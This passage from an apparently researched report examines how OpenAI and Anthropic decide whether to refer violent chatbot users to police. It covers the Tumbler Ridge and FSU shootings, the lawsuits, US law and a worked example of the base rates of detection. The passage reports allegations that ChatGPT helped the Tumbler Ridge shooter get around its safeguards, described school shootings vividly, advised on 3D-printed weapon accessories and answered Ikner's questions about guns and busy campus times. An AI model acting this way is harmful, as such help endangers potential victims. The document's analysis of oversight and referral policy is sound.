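OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public. The company says it contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices the town, on its own initiative after learning of the shooting, AJC (2026) reported. According to police documents described in CTV News' *Unsealed Tumbler Ridge documents highlight police response, investigation* (2026), at least some of the information came through the FBI, which told the RCMP on 15 February that OpenAI had located two accounts. The Wall Street Journal made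 the June ban public some days later. The Next Web reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in April for the company's silence.

### "Credible and imminent planning"

O'Leary wrote that in June 2025 OpenAI "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. The full criteria are not public, but "credible", "imminent" and "planning" each exclude a different kind of case.

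"Credible" means that a reviewer has to believe the user is serious and able to act. This protects novelists, gamers and people who are only venting. The families allege in their lawsuits that OpenAI's investigators thought Van Rootselaar posed a credible threat to real people. If so, her case met this requirement and was not referred because of the other two words.

OpenAI hasn't said whether "imminent" means within hours, days or weeks. The company was right in June 2025 that the attack was not imminent, because it was eight months away. American prosecutors allege that the shooter discussed preparations with a man in Washington State from November onwards, and that in January she was still considering whether to attack her old school or a mall. A rule that requires imminence would therefore have ruled out alerting police in June even if the reviewers had known when she would attack. That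 is a serious fault in the rule, since police and doctors can do more with eight months' notice than with a day's.

"Planning" requires preparation, such as choosing a target, weapon or date. Someone can write about shooting people for days without mentioning any of these, and do the practical planning somewhere else. Van Rootselaar allegedly did hers on Discord, a messaging service. The word "and" makes the phrase stricter, because a case has to satisfy every part of it.

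OpenAI also gave reporters a looser version of the threshold, which AJC quoted as an imminent and credible *risk* of serious physical harm to others. That wording is easier to meet than one that requires a plan. If it was the written rule, OpenAI may have applied the rule more strictly than its wording required.

### The revised criteria

OpenAI says it had already begun to change the rule before the shooting. In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary wrote that "several months ago" the company brought in mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts to refine its criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts now help assess difficult cases. The criteria are also more flexible, to allow for a user who never discusses "the target, means, and timing" of an attack but may still pose a risk of imminent violence.

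OpenAI repeated both points in its April post on community safety and described the stages of review in more detail. Reviewers first decide whether to dismiss a flagged case, ban the user or escalate. A small number of cases then go to a deeper investigation, which rates the overall risk against structured criteria.

The table applies the old and new wording to four invented conversations. The results are an interpretation of OpenAI's published descriptions, because the criteria themselves are secret.

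| Conversation | "Credible and imminent planning" | Revised criteria |
|---|---|---|
| A man names his former workplace, has a gun and says he will go there on Friday | Referral | Referral |
| A teenager describes shooting people over several days but gives no place, weapon or date | No referral, because there is no plan | Possible referral after experts assess the case |
| A man with a gun names a target and says he will act next summer | No referral, because the attack is not imminent | Unclear, because the risk must still be imminent |
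| A novelist works on a chapter about a school shooting | No referral | No referral |

The teenager's conversation is the closest to what is publicly known of Van Rootselaar's first account, so the change most likely to have led to a referral is the one that lets staff report a user without an explicit plan. The experts might also have made a difference, since people who assess threats for a living may read days of violent scenarios differently from staff who mainly enforce a usage policy. O'Leary did not attribute the different result to either change. The word "imminent" remains, and a strict reviewer could still cite it as a reason not to refer a case like Van Rootselaar's to the police.

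O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would refer the June account "if it were discovered today". That is easy to say now that the user has killed eight people, and outsiders cannot check it without the criteria and the conversations. A fairer test would be to mix her June messages with those of other users OpenAI banned for violence, remove the names, and ask outside reviewers which ones meet the new criteria. That would also show how many harmless people the company would now report.

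Global News asked OpenAI exactly when it had changed its rules and got no answer. If the new criteria were in force by December 2025, for example, the company had more than a month to apply them to the accounts it had banned under the old ones. O'Leary's letter does not mention such a check. The check would have been a fairly small job because staff had already read those conversations, and by OpenAI's own reasoning it would have led to a police report before the shooting.

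The April post also drops the "may" in OpenAI's older one and says "we notify law enforcement" when conversations indicate an imminent and credible risk to others. That weakens the prosecutors' complaint about the lack of a mandatory policy, but the sentence describes the company's practice, and OpenAI can rewrite it at any time.

### What ChatGPT allegedly told her

For the first seven months, the public argument was mostly about OpenAI's decision not to alert police. In September, the magazine Mother Jones published an account of the conversations. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) says ChatGPT allegedly described gun violence in a school vividly and helped Van Rootselaar get around its safeguards. The magazine's article does not describe its sources. According to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge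 ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026), the federal government responded that the article raised "serious questions" about OpenAI, and the journalist who wrote it was still waiting for answers from the company.

In November, a further report alleged that ChatGPT gave the shooter advice on 3D-printed weapon accessories and took part in violent fantasies during the months before the attack (summarised in Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*).

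If these reports are accurate, ChatGPT facilitated violence in this case, and Tumbler Ridge, unlike either suicide, supports the prosecutors' request that chatbots withhold some information about guns. The reports also make the second account more important, because any of these exchanges after June 2025 were presumably on that account, which OpenAI says it did not know about. A looser referral threshold has no effect on conversations that no reviewer sees. O'Leary promised better detection of returning users and periodic reassessment of the scores at which the automated systems flag violence. For this attacker, those two promises could matter as much as the new criteria.

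### The lawsuits and OpenAI's answer

Gebala's parents sued OpenAI first, on 9 March, alleging that it knew the shooter was planning a mass attack, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI sued by parents of girl critically wounded in Canada school shooting* (2026). On 29 April seven families, including hers, sued OpenAI and Altman in the federal court in San Francisco. Their claims include negligence, wrongful death, product liability, and aiding and abetting the attack, according to their law firm, Edelson PC (2026). Students, teachers and a principal who were at the school filed another 30 complaints on 2 September.

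The plaintiffs sued in California partly because they could seek more money there. Canadian courts cap damages for pain and suffering, and the families' Vancouver lawyers said the largest punitive award in Canadian history was $1.5 million, Darpan Magazine (2026) reported.

The April suits blame the model GPT-4o as well as the company's managers. Michigan Public (2026) reported the allegation that an automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning" and that a safety team then urged management to notify the authorities. That label appears to conflict with OpenAI's later statement that it had found no credible and imminent planning. Both can be true, because a classifier's label is only a reason for someone to review the account, and the reviewers may have judged the content to be fantasy. If the families' lawyers obtain the reviewers' notes, they will probably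 check first whether the reviewers saw evidence of planning.

The plaintiffs also allege a motive. According to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge, B.C. lawsuits filed in California court against OpenAI*, the suits call the decision "a question of corporate survival", arguing that a referral would have revealed how often OpenAI identifies its own users as threats to life. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reported that the September complaints accuse Chris Lehane, who runs the company's public relations and policy, or someone under him, of making the decision, and Altman of approving it. The plaintiffs make this claim "on information and belief", meaning they think it is true but cannot yet prove it.

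Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision. Kwon, who oversees the investigators and the legal department, also denied that political or public relations considerations play any part. The statement Bond quotes does not address whether investigators recommended a referral or whether anyone overruled them. Those questions may matter more to the families' negligence claim than which executive was involved, because a company is in a worse position if its own specialists found a threat and asked it to act than if it missed the threat.

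OpenAI has also asked the American judge to send the cases to Canada. In its motion, summarised in MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026), the company argues that the victims, police officers, mental health providers and much of the evidence about causes are in British Columbia, where a California court cannot compel witnesses. This argument is convenient for a defendant facing American damages, but it is partly right, because nobody can work out what a referral to police would have achieved without hearing from the officers who would have received it.

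### What Canadian governments and police have done

Solomon summoned OpenAI's safety team to Ottawa on 23 February (Osman, 2026, *AI minister summons OpenAI safety team to Ottawa after Tumbler Ridge tragedy*). He and the ministers of justice, public safety and culture were involved in the talks that week. The Logic reported that the government reconvened an expert panel on online harms and threatened legislation unless OpenAI made changes.

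OpenAI sent its letter two days after the meeting. Besides the changes to referrals and detection, the company promised to give Canadian police a direct point of contact and to offer users crisis resources suited to their region. In a half-hour video call with Solomon in early March, Altman agreed to include Canadian mental health and legal experts in the office that assesses threats.

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, asked the federal government for standards that would apply to every AI company across Canada, with clear thresholds for reporting credible risks, the B.C. government (2026) announced. Such standards would address a weakness CIPPIC identifies: companies decide for themselves whether to report a user and are accountable to nobody when they get it wrong.

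In September the province also sued OpenAI in California. In its complaint, it asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). A British Columbia lawyer who writes as kylaleelawyer calls failure to warn a real legal theory but a difficult one. American law doesn't usually hold one party liable for failing to warn about another's crime, so the province needs to show why OpenAI had a duty to warn. The lawyer thinks the strength of the case is the province's claim that OpenAI's own staff had identified the danger and knew whom to call.

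The police have published few conclusions. The province's public safety minister said in May that their investigation was in its final stages and that a coroner's inquest had been called, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general to provide update on legal options* (2026). However, *Tumbler Ridge RCMP detachment updates on shooting investigation* (Hitchins, 2026) reported that the RCMP described the investigation as "active and ongoing" in July. The force has not ruled out charges. CTV News and other outlets went to court for the police's warrant applications and got hundreds of heavily redacted pages. These show that the RCMP sought an order in March for the subscriber details of both ChatGPT accounts, but they don't reveal what Van Rootselaar wrote. As of August, the inquest had not begun. An inquest jury in British Columbia can recommend changes but cannot find anyone legally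 at fault.

### Would a referral have stopped the attack?

The RCMP already knew her when OpenAI decided not to alert them. Global News (2026) reported that officers had been to her home several times over her mental health and had at times taken her into custody for assessment. Their last such visit, over self-harm among other things, was in the spring of 2025, shortly before OpenAI banned her.

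They also knew there were guns in the house. Police had seized some "a couple of years ago" and returned them after the lawful owner successfully petitioned a court, according to Global News. Elenore Sturko, a former RCMP officer who sits in the provincial legislature, told CJDC-TV that an owner has a legal right to apply for the return of seized guns.

Accounts conflict on whether any of the returned guns was used in the attack. In the first days of the investigation, the B.C. RCMP's *Investigative update on Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) stated that police had never seized the shotgun thought to have killed the two victims at home, or the main gun fired at the school. In November, Global News' *Court filing claims RCMP allegedly returned gun later used in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reported an allegation that the RCMP had held one of the weapons and given it back.

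If OpenAI had alerted police, they would have learned that a teenager they knew mainly as a danger to herself was writing about shooting other people. Canadian police can ask a judge for a warrant to seize guns from someone who cannot safely keep them, and can act without one in an emergency. They can also take someone to hospital under British Columbia's Mental Health Act if the person appears to have a mental disorder and to be a danger to others. They might not have been able to charge her, since it is unclear whether violent messages typed to a chatbot count as threats in criminal law. The quickest useful step might have required no legal power, since an officer could have told her mother about the messages and asked her to store the guns somewhere else.

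A referral could have prevented the attack only if four things happened. OpenAI had to give police enough information to identify the shooter, which it probably could have done, since it matched an account to her name after the shooting. The report had to reach the local detachment, though the company had not yet set up the direct contact it later promised Canada. Officers then had to act on the report. Finally, whatever they did had to last eight months or change the course of her illness. If, for illustration, each step had a two-in-three chance of happening once the previous one had, the chance of all four would be about one in five.

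The real figure could be much higher or lower. But if the reviewers thought the threat was credible, about a one-in-five chance of preventing eight deaths is enough to justify calling the police. It would not be enough in an ordinary negligence case, where the plaintiffs have to show that the harm would probably not have happened without the negligence. British Columbia's statement that one call *could* have prevented the shooting is therefore easy to accept, but it falls short of what a court will require.

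The hardest of the four to judge is whether the effect would have lasted, which depends largely on when the seized guns were returned. According to a relative, they came back to the house only about a month before the shooting. If that is right, a referral in June 2025 would have been on file when the owner asked for them, and might have changed the decision. If they came back before that June, police would have had to seize them again. The court documents that could settle this were under seal when Global News reported on them in February. It is also possible that a referral would have made no difference, because police already knew of a history of psychiatric crises, which is stronger evidence than most referrals would contain, and the guns were still returned.

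A referral in December or January would have had a better chance of preventing the attack than one in June. By that winter, according to the American charges, Van Rootselaar was making practical preparations and had told at least one person. James Cody Bryant, the man in Washington State, faces a charge of conspiracy to murder. Prosecutors allege that he tried to talk her out of the attack but told nobody about it, and eventually agreed to broadcast it. OpenAI could have alerted police that winter only based on her second account. Neither OpenAI nor the police have released her conversations there, so it is not publicly known whether they gave the company grounds to do so.

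No single proceeding is well placed to gather all of this. The inquest can question the officers who visited the house, but it probably cannot compel OpenAI's staff in San Francisco to explain what they read in June 2025. The California court can compel the staff to testify, but probably not the officers.

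## When a company should report a user to police or a crisis team

OpenAI set the threshold for reporting users that it applied to the Tumbler Ridge account, and American law leaves other chatbot companies about as free to set their own. *Between 988 and 911*, a 2026 report from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, proposes a more structured approach. The title refers to the American crisis line, 988, and emergency number, 911.

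### Three routes

The NYU report is about people who tell a chatbot about violence before they have threatened anyone in public, before police know of them and sometimes before they have broken any law. It separates what a company does about its own user, such as closing an account, from what it tells the government. A worrying conversation can take one of three routes:

- The company refers a threat of serious violence to the authorities if it is credible, specific and imminent, and only after a person has reviewed it.
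- The company uses its own discretion over content that is concerning but not clearly illegal.
- Where the case is linked to a personal crisis, 988 is a possible source of support.

Under the proposal, the company would have to report the man from the warehouse to the police, because he named a place and a day. The proposal probably would have left OpenAI to decide whether to report Van Rootselaar's first account. As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, she described shootings in June 2025 without giving a target or a date, so her messages were not specific. The proposal sets a higher bar for reporting than OpenAI's revised criteria, which allow a report even if the user never mentions a target, means or timing.

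The proposal would still have made a difference in her case, because OpenAI would have had to publish a threshold in advance, and the families could now compare its decision with that threshold. The central requirement is that chatbot providers maintain, disclose and follow a violence escalation policy, a written procedure for deciding what happens to such conversations. The policy would come with privacy protections, and companies would have no general duty to monitor users. Companies would be judged on whether they followed their policy in good faith. Presumably a company would be held accountable for ignoring its own procedure but not for a reviewer's honest mistake.

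The prosecutors' phrase "when warranted" would not help a reviewer decide whether to report the teenager who writes violent scenarios for days. Their letter, as quoted by ABC News, also accuses platforms of failing to report "significant risks," which is no more help. Their complaint that OpenAI has no mandatory policy could lead to a law requiring companies to report every threat of a certain kind, or to follow a policy they have published.

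The NYU report takes the second course, which seems wiser. A company that is penalized for missing threats but not for reporting harmless people will report nearly everyone. American financial institutions face roughly those incentives when they look for money laundering, and they file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year. The weakness of the NYU approach is that a company could write a policy so narrow that it almost never applies, though publishing the policy would at least let prosecutors and journalists see that.

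### What American law allows and requires

The main federal statute is the Stored Communications Act of 1986, which generally forbids companies that carry or store the public's electronic messages from disclosing the contents. In an emergency, a provider may give messages to a government agency if the provider believes in good faith that "danger of death or serious physical injury to any person" requires disclosure without delay.

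This standard is more permissive than OpenAI's old threshold. A provider needs only an honest belief, so it does not break the law by being wrong. "Any person" includes the user, so OpenAI's practice of not referring suicidal users to police is a choice, not a legal requirement. Congress also removed "immediate" before "danger" in 2002, so a company could argue that days of messages about shooting people amount to an emergency even if they give no date for an attack. The longer the company waits, though, the harder it becomes to argue that disclosure was urgent.

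The exception is less helpful for the other half of the prosecutors' request, referral to mental health crisis teams. It covers disclosure only to a governmental entity, which the Act defines as an American federal, state or local agency. Non-profit organisations run most 988 centres and many mobile crisis teams, so a company would need another legal basis, most obviously consent in its terms of service, to send them a conversation. The definition also excludes foreign police, which may be why OpenAI has passed warnings about users abroad through the FBI.

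The Act may not cover chatbots. Congress wrote it with email and remote data processing in mind, and a chatbot company, unlike an email provider, writes half of each conversation. If the Act does not apply, the main limits on reporting a user are the company's own privacy policy and state privacy law.

The Act doesn't require companies to report anyone. American law doesn't generally require people who learn of a planned crime to tell the police either. 虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), an article on a Chinese business news site about the first known arrest of this kind, criticises letting companies disclose in an emergency when no outside body sets the standard.

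One exception is a federal law that requires online companies to report apparent child sexual abuse material to a national clearing house, but does not require them to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. The NYU proposal similarly sets rules for what a company finds but imposes no general duty to look. This approach is much harder to apply to violence. An abusive image is illegal in itself, and software can match it against known copies, but the same sentence about a shooting might come from someone planning one or from a screenwriter.

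The Fourth Amendment is another reason to avoid a duty to monitor. Courts have mostly treated a company's voluntary scan of its own service as a private search, which the amendment does not cover. If the government required the scan, defendants could argue that it was a warrantless government search, and prosecutors might lose the evidence.

States have gone further on suicide. Nearly a dozen now require operators of companion chatbots to detect suicidal content and connect users to resources such as the 988 crisis line, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*. As the forum describes them, these laws do not require companies to identify the user to anyone.

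### The therapist's duty

People who think companies should have a duty to report often point to therapists. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a woman the psychologist could identify as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. Officers questioned Poddar, thought him rational and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

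In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who determines, or by professional standards should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That can mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking some other step. Many states adopted a version of the duty, while others permit a warning but don't require it. The psychologist in the case did call the police, but neither he nor his colleagues warned the person in danger, so the case is a poor argument for only calling the police.

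There is a good case for extending some of this to chatbots. People confide in them much as they do in therapists, and staff who have read a threat know something the victim does not. Making a call takes the company very little effort. TribLive reported that Ateev Mehrotra, a doctor who studied how chatbots answer questions about suicide, contrasted clinicians' responsibility to intervene with chatbots that "put it right back on the person".

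But a therapist has met the patient, has training in judging danger and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while a reviewer at an AI company has only a transcript. The law also protects most of what patients tell their therapists from disclosure in court. Chatbot users have no comparable privilege, so they could be reported as a therapist's patients can be, but without the same legal protection.

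The duty would also be hard to apply to mass shootings. In 1980 the California court declined to impose a duty to warn when a young offender had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. A threat against a former girlfriend resembles *Tarasoff*, while a threat against "a school" may be closer to the 1980 case.

The words "should have determined" are the main reason not to apply the whole doctrine to AI companies. A company that stores a billion people's conversations could be sued after almost any murder over something its classifier should have caught. A narrower duty could apply only once a trained reviewer has concluded that a threat is credible. By the families' account, the Tumbler Ridge case would have triggered that duty. But a company could avoid the duty by employing no reviewers, so the duty would need to be paired with something like NYU's required policy.

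### How often attackers reveal their plans

Referral can work only if attackers reveal their intent beforehand, and many do. Threat-assessment specialists call this leakage. A 2002 US Secret Service and Department of Education study of 37 school attacks found that in 81 per cent of them, at least one other person had known the attacker was considering or planning it. A 2018 FBI study of 63 active shooters found leakage in 56 per cent of cases. It was much more common among the few shooters under 18 than among adults.

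Among the shooters whose planning time the FBI could determine, about three-quarters had planned for at least a week. This is another reason not to require that an attack be imminent before a company reports a user.

Both studies predate chatbots and count what attackers told other people or posted. Someone who hides a plan from his friends might still describe it to ChatGPT, so leakage to chatbots could be more common. It could also become rarer once people know that staff may read what they type. Both studies also start from people who attacked and look back, so they don't show how many of the people who write about a shooting will carry one out, which is the figure a reviewer needs.

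### 120 people among 1.2 billion

That figure is very small at the scale of ChatGPT, which 1.2 billion people use each week. To illustrate with hypothetical rates, suppose that one user in 10 million, or 120 people, is planning an attack, and that a classifier catches 99 per cent of them and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would find about 119 planners and wrongly flag 1.2 million other people, so roughly one flagged user in 10,000 would be planning an attack.

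The table follows the flagged users through human review, assuming that reviewers pass on 90 per cent of planners and 1 per cent of harmless users. A deeper investigation then keeps 80 per cent of the remaining planners and 1 per cent of the remaining harmless users. The last two rows start again with a stricter classifier, which catches only 70 per cent of planners but wrongly flags one harmless user in 100,000.

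| Stage | Planners remaining | Harmless users remaining | Planners as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose classifier | 119 | 1,200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Loose classifier, then human review | 107 | 12,000 | 1 in 113 |
| Loose classifier, human review, then investigation | 86 | 120 | about 4 in 10 |
| Strict classifier | 84 | 12,000 | 1 in 144 |
| Strict classifier, then human review | 76 | 120 | about 4 in 10 |

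Both systems end with about 200 referrals a week, and around 40 per cent of them concern real planners. The loose classifier finds ten more planners. If reviewing a conversation takes five minutes and a deeper investigation takes an hour, finding those ten requires 2,500 full-time reviewers instead of 25, plus about 300 investigators. The greater harm is again to privacy, since staff would read the conversations of nearly 1.2 million more harmless people every week.

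A company can make this choice easier by having a second AI system read flagged conversations before any person does. OpenAI lists reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, among its detection tools. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers that cannot keep up with the volume, which suggests why OpenAI needs these models.

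The assumptions are generous to the reviewers. They will probably misjudge more than 1 per cent of the harmless conversations they see, because those are the ones that look most like threats. If only half of the planners mentioned their plans to ChatGPT, every figure in the planners' column would halve while the harmless column stayed the same, and about one referral in four would concern a planner.

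### The referrals so far

Rijo (2026) reported in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* that the company made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026. That is about 15 a week, far fewer than in the illustration, so people planning violence may be rarer than the illustration assumes, or OpenAI's threshold for referral may be stricter. The company wrote that the referrals were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". It did not give earlier totals or say how many referrals led to an arrest, a charge or no action.

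The most detailed public account of a referral concerns Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old former Goldman Sachs analyst in Florida. After a break-up in March 2026, he told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. OpenAI's systems flagged the messages, its reviewers read them, and the company told the FBI. In May, federal agents gave two months of his messages to the county sheriff's office, according to 凤凰网's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese report relaying USA Today's coverage. A deputy who read the messages thought they showed rehearsal and planning rather than vague venting.

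Officers went to check that the woman was safe, which nobody had done for Tarasoff. She had kept screenshots of threatening messages Zhou had sent her directly. He pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking. The judge withheld a formal conviction and gave him eight years' probation. 虎嗅网 reports that he may not contact her or own a gun during that time. Nobody can know whether he would have attacked her, but the referral brought police to a frightened woman and led to a court order protecting her from a man who had written about killing her. Few cases will be as clear, because few users name a victim who has her own evidence.

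In a less clear-cut case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil who had allegedly discussed killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. The FBI alerted Brazil's justice ministry. Police held the farmer for 54 days, then released him with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. Rijo writes that his lawyer objects that OpenAI handed over the farmer's messages but not ChatGPT's replies.

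The deputy in Florida also saw only the user's side of the conversation. Companies should give police the chatbot's replies too. A reply can show that the user was writing fiction, or that the chatbot suggested an idea that seemed to be the user's. Leaving the replies out also hides any encouragement by the chatbot from the police.

Anthropic has made at least two referrals, both described in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* (Brinsa, 2026). In August a user claimed to have bought an AR-15 and named the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as his target. Anthropic called the San Francisco police nearly four days later. The man said he had been joking, and by early September police had not arrested him. Six weeks after his messages, a woman in Florida told Claude that she would shoot up the local sheriff's office, and the next night she told it that she had a new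 gun. Deputies arrested her at home, and prosecutors charged her with a felony. According to the sheriff, she said she used Claude as a diary.

Both reports seem justified given what the reviewers could see. Reviewers cannot tell a joke about a named man and a rifle from a threat until somebody checks. Brinsa objects that Anthropic does not publish who decides to report a user, how fast or by what threshold. Nearly four days is slow for a threat a company considers imminent, and without a published target for response time, nobody can tell whether Anthropic missed one.

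OpenAI has promised a community safety report every six months, starting in early 2027, but has not committed to including referral counts. It already publishes figures for requests from governments. It received 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, up from ten in the previous half-year, when it disclosed data in response to one. If OpenAI also published the number of referrals and their outcomes, outsiders could replace the invented percentages in the table with real ones.

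### Surveillance, silence and armed police

Gun owners have a particular reason to worry about human review. *Could Asking ChatGPT About Guns Put You on Law Enforcement's Radar?* (Edwards, 2026), published on the gun-rights site Bearing Arms on the day of the prosecutors' letters, raised the prospect of police scrutiny. An ordinary question about hunting rifles should not lead to a review. However, a classifier that counts a gun as a sign of danger will flag an angry gun owner sooner than an equally angry person without a gun. Some of that is reasonable, because the gun owner has the means to act. Keeping the harmless conversations after review would be much less reasonable, because the company would then hold a list of gun owners and a record of their worst moments. Deleting false positives promptly would answer much of this objection, and the prosecutors could add that to their request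 without reducing safety.

Fear of being reported may also keep people from asking for help. Laura Reiley's daughter Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old health policy analyst, confided in ChatGPT before her suicide. Reiley discussed with CrisisTalk whether it should have reported the danger to someone who could have stepped in. But she has also written that Sophie hid her darkest thoughts from her human therapist, perhaps because she feared being committed to hospital. If ChatGPT had been known to report people, Sophie might have hidden those thoughts from it as well.

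The evidence that people stop confiding when they might be reported is suggestive at best. The economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over several decades and found in 2014 that homicides rose by about 5 per cent where therapists had a mandatory duty to warn. Patients may have stopped confiding, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients, but a single comparison of states can't rule out other causes. Techdirt's *More Liability Will Make AI Chatbots Worse At Preventing Suicide* makes a related argument about lawsuits. It cites a study of Replika, a companion app, in which 30 of about 1,000 students said the app had helped them avoid suicide. The study relied on the students' own reports and had no comparison group.

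Even weak evidence of this kind matters because few referrals would stop an attack and many people use chatbots to talk about despair. It supports a much higher threshold for reporting suicidal users than for reporting users who threaten others. Some users do both, like Zhou, who wrote of killing his former girlfriend and then himself. In those cases, the company should base its decision on the danger to the other person.

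Police visits can be deadly. When OpenAI first described its referrals, the technology site Futurism collected objections from readers who feared that armed officers would make a mental health crisis worse. Police had already killed one man whose delusions the site linked to a chatbot. Futurism also asked how OpenAI would stop swatters, hoaxers who could pose as someone else and type threats to send police to that person's door. A reviewer can partly guard against swatters, because a new account that contains only threats looks different from one with months of homework and recipes, but has no similar way to check how an officer will behave.

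Sending a crisis team instead of police is a good option for suicidal users without weapons. But the prosecutors' request covers only conversations that involve guns, and many mobile crisis teams will not go to a call involving a gun unless police come too. Crisis teams are also scarce in much of the country. General chatbots can't call or text 911 or alert a local dispatch centre, as Police1, a police trade publication, points out. Staff have to work out where the user is and find the right local number.

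Companies can also act without calling police or a crisis team. OpenAI can notify a parent whose account is linked to a teenager's when its systems and reviewers detect that the teenager is in acute distress, and in April it announced a similar feature that lets adults name a trusted contact. ThroughLine, a contractor that directs distressed users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to crisis services, is exploring a chatbot for people drawn to violent extremism, The Express Tribune reported. If a suicidal man has a gun in the house and has named his brother as a trusted contact, calling the brother is probably the best first step. The brother can go over, stay the night and take the gun when he leaves, and he is much less likely than a patrol officer to frighten the man. If the man has named nobody, or nobody answers and he writes that he is about to act, the company should call the police despite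 the risk.

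## The Florida State University shooting and the charge that ChatGPT assisted

On 17 April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured six at Florida State University (FSU) in Tallahassee. The accused, Phoenix Ikner, was a 20-year-old student who had used ChatGPT for more than a year. That morning he told it about his despair, then asked about school shootings, the student union and guns, and it answered. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has since opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI and sued the company.

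Press accounts do not list the FSU shooting among the three examples in the prosecutors' letters, although the case bears more directly than any of them on whether a chatbot helped someone commit violence. The main complaint in the FSU case is that ChatGPT gave useful answers, while in the two suicides it is that a chatbot approved of what the user meant to do.

### The attack and the trial

The attack killed Robert Morales, 57, and Tiru Chabba, 45. Police shot Ikner in the jaw within three minutes of the start of the attack, according to WBBJ's *Alleged Florida State shooter used ChatGPT to plan attack, victim’s attorneys claim* (2026). Investigators say he used the former service weapon of his stepmother, a sheriff's deputy (Payne, 2025).

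News reports give five, six or seven injured. Six has the best support because it appears in Florida's complaint against OpenAI and in Police1's *Florida State University campus shooting records show police response*, which draws on evidence the State Attorney's Office released. An April 2026 NPR story gives five in the version Michigan Public published, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026), and six in WYSU's version (2026). Futurism's *The Florida Mass Shooter's Conversations With ChatGPT* gives seven, which may come from the seven counts of attempted murder Ikner faces, but that charge doesn't require an injury.

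He has pleaded not guilty to those counts and to two of first-degree murder, and prosecutors are seeking the death penalty. The trial has been postponed from November 2025 to March 2026, then to October, and now to June 2027 (Chaney, 2026, *Campus community waiting for closure after another FSU shooting trial delay*). In May, Ikner's lawyer argued that the chatbot conversations and Uthmeier's investigation had made the case complicated. Judge Lance Neff disagreed (WUWF, 2026), but the trial was later postponed again.

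The conversations could help either side without requiring the jury to blame ChatGPT. Prosecutors can use the questions about the student union as evidence of planning, and the defence can use a year of suicidal messages to argue against a death sentence.

### What Ikner asked

The Washington Times (2026) reported that Ikner exchanged more than 200 messages with ChatGPT. That figure seems to refer to the court exhibits, which WBBJ puts at more than 270 photos and conversations. The State Attorney's Office counts more than 13,000 messages in the full record, according to News4JAX (2026).

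Orlando Weekly published the most detailed account of Ikner's conversations with ChatGPT, by the news site Florida Phoenix. From March 2024, Ikner asked ChatGPT about homework, haircuts, his weight and girls who had rejected him. He also called himself an "incel", identified with fascists and asked at least three times about Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. He repeatedly mentioned suicide during that year, and on the night before the shooting he wrote that God had given up on him.

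Published accounts do not give a time for every message on the day of the shooting, and some appear in a different order in Florida's complaint. The broad order was as follows.

| What Ikner raised | Why a harmless person might raise it |
|---|---|
| His life seemed pointless and he had suicidal thoughts | Many unhappy people confide in chatbots |
| How the country would react to a shooting at FSU | A student might fear one |
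| How many victims it takes to get media coverage, and whether a shooting at FSU would get it | A journalism student might ask |
| What happens to school shooters, and when the student union is busiest | The news prompts the first, and lunch the second |
| How to use a handgun and a shotgun | New gun owners need to know |
| How to make a shotgun ready to fire, three minutes before the attack | A beginner at a range might ask |

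WKMG's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026) reported that ChatGPT tried to console him at first. It also mentioned the 988 crisis line at least once during the year. But WBBJ found no sign in the logs that it ever confronted him about his suicidal thoughts or his questions about the campus and guns. When he asked about ammunition, it did ask what he planned to use it for, but as part of an offer to recommend a suitable gun.

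The last exchange has had the most attention, but it may have contributed least to the deaths. It was about a shotgun, and according to Florida's complaint, a handgun killed both victims. This helps OpenAI only a little, because ChatGPT had also explained how to use that kind of handgun.

Officials have also described some of the questions in more incriminating terms than Ikner used. Uthmeier said Ikner asked what time to go to campus to encounter more people, but in the logs he asked when the union was busiest. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) says he asked how many people he would need to kill to become notorious, but the logged question was how many victims it usually takes to get on the media. Both paraphrases add a purpose that Ikner left out, which is a large difference in a case about what his messages revealed.

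### The criminal investigation

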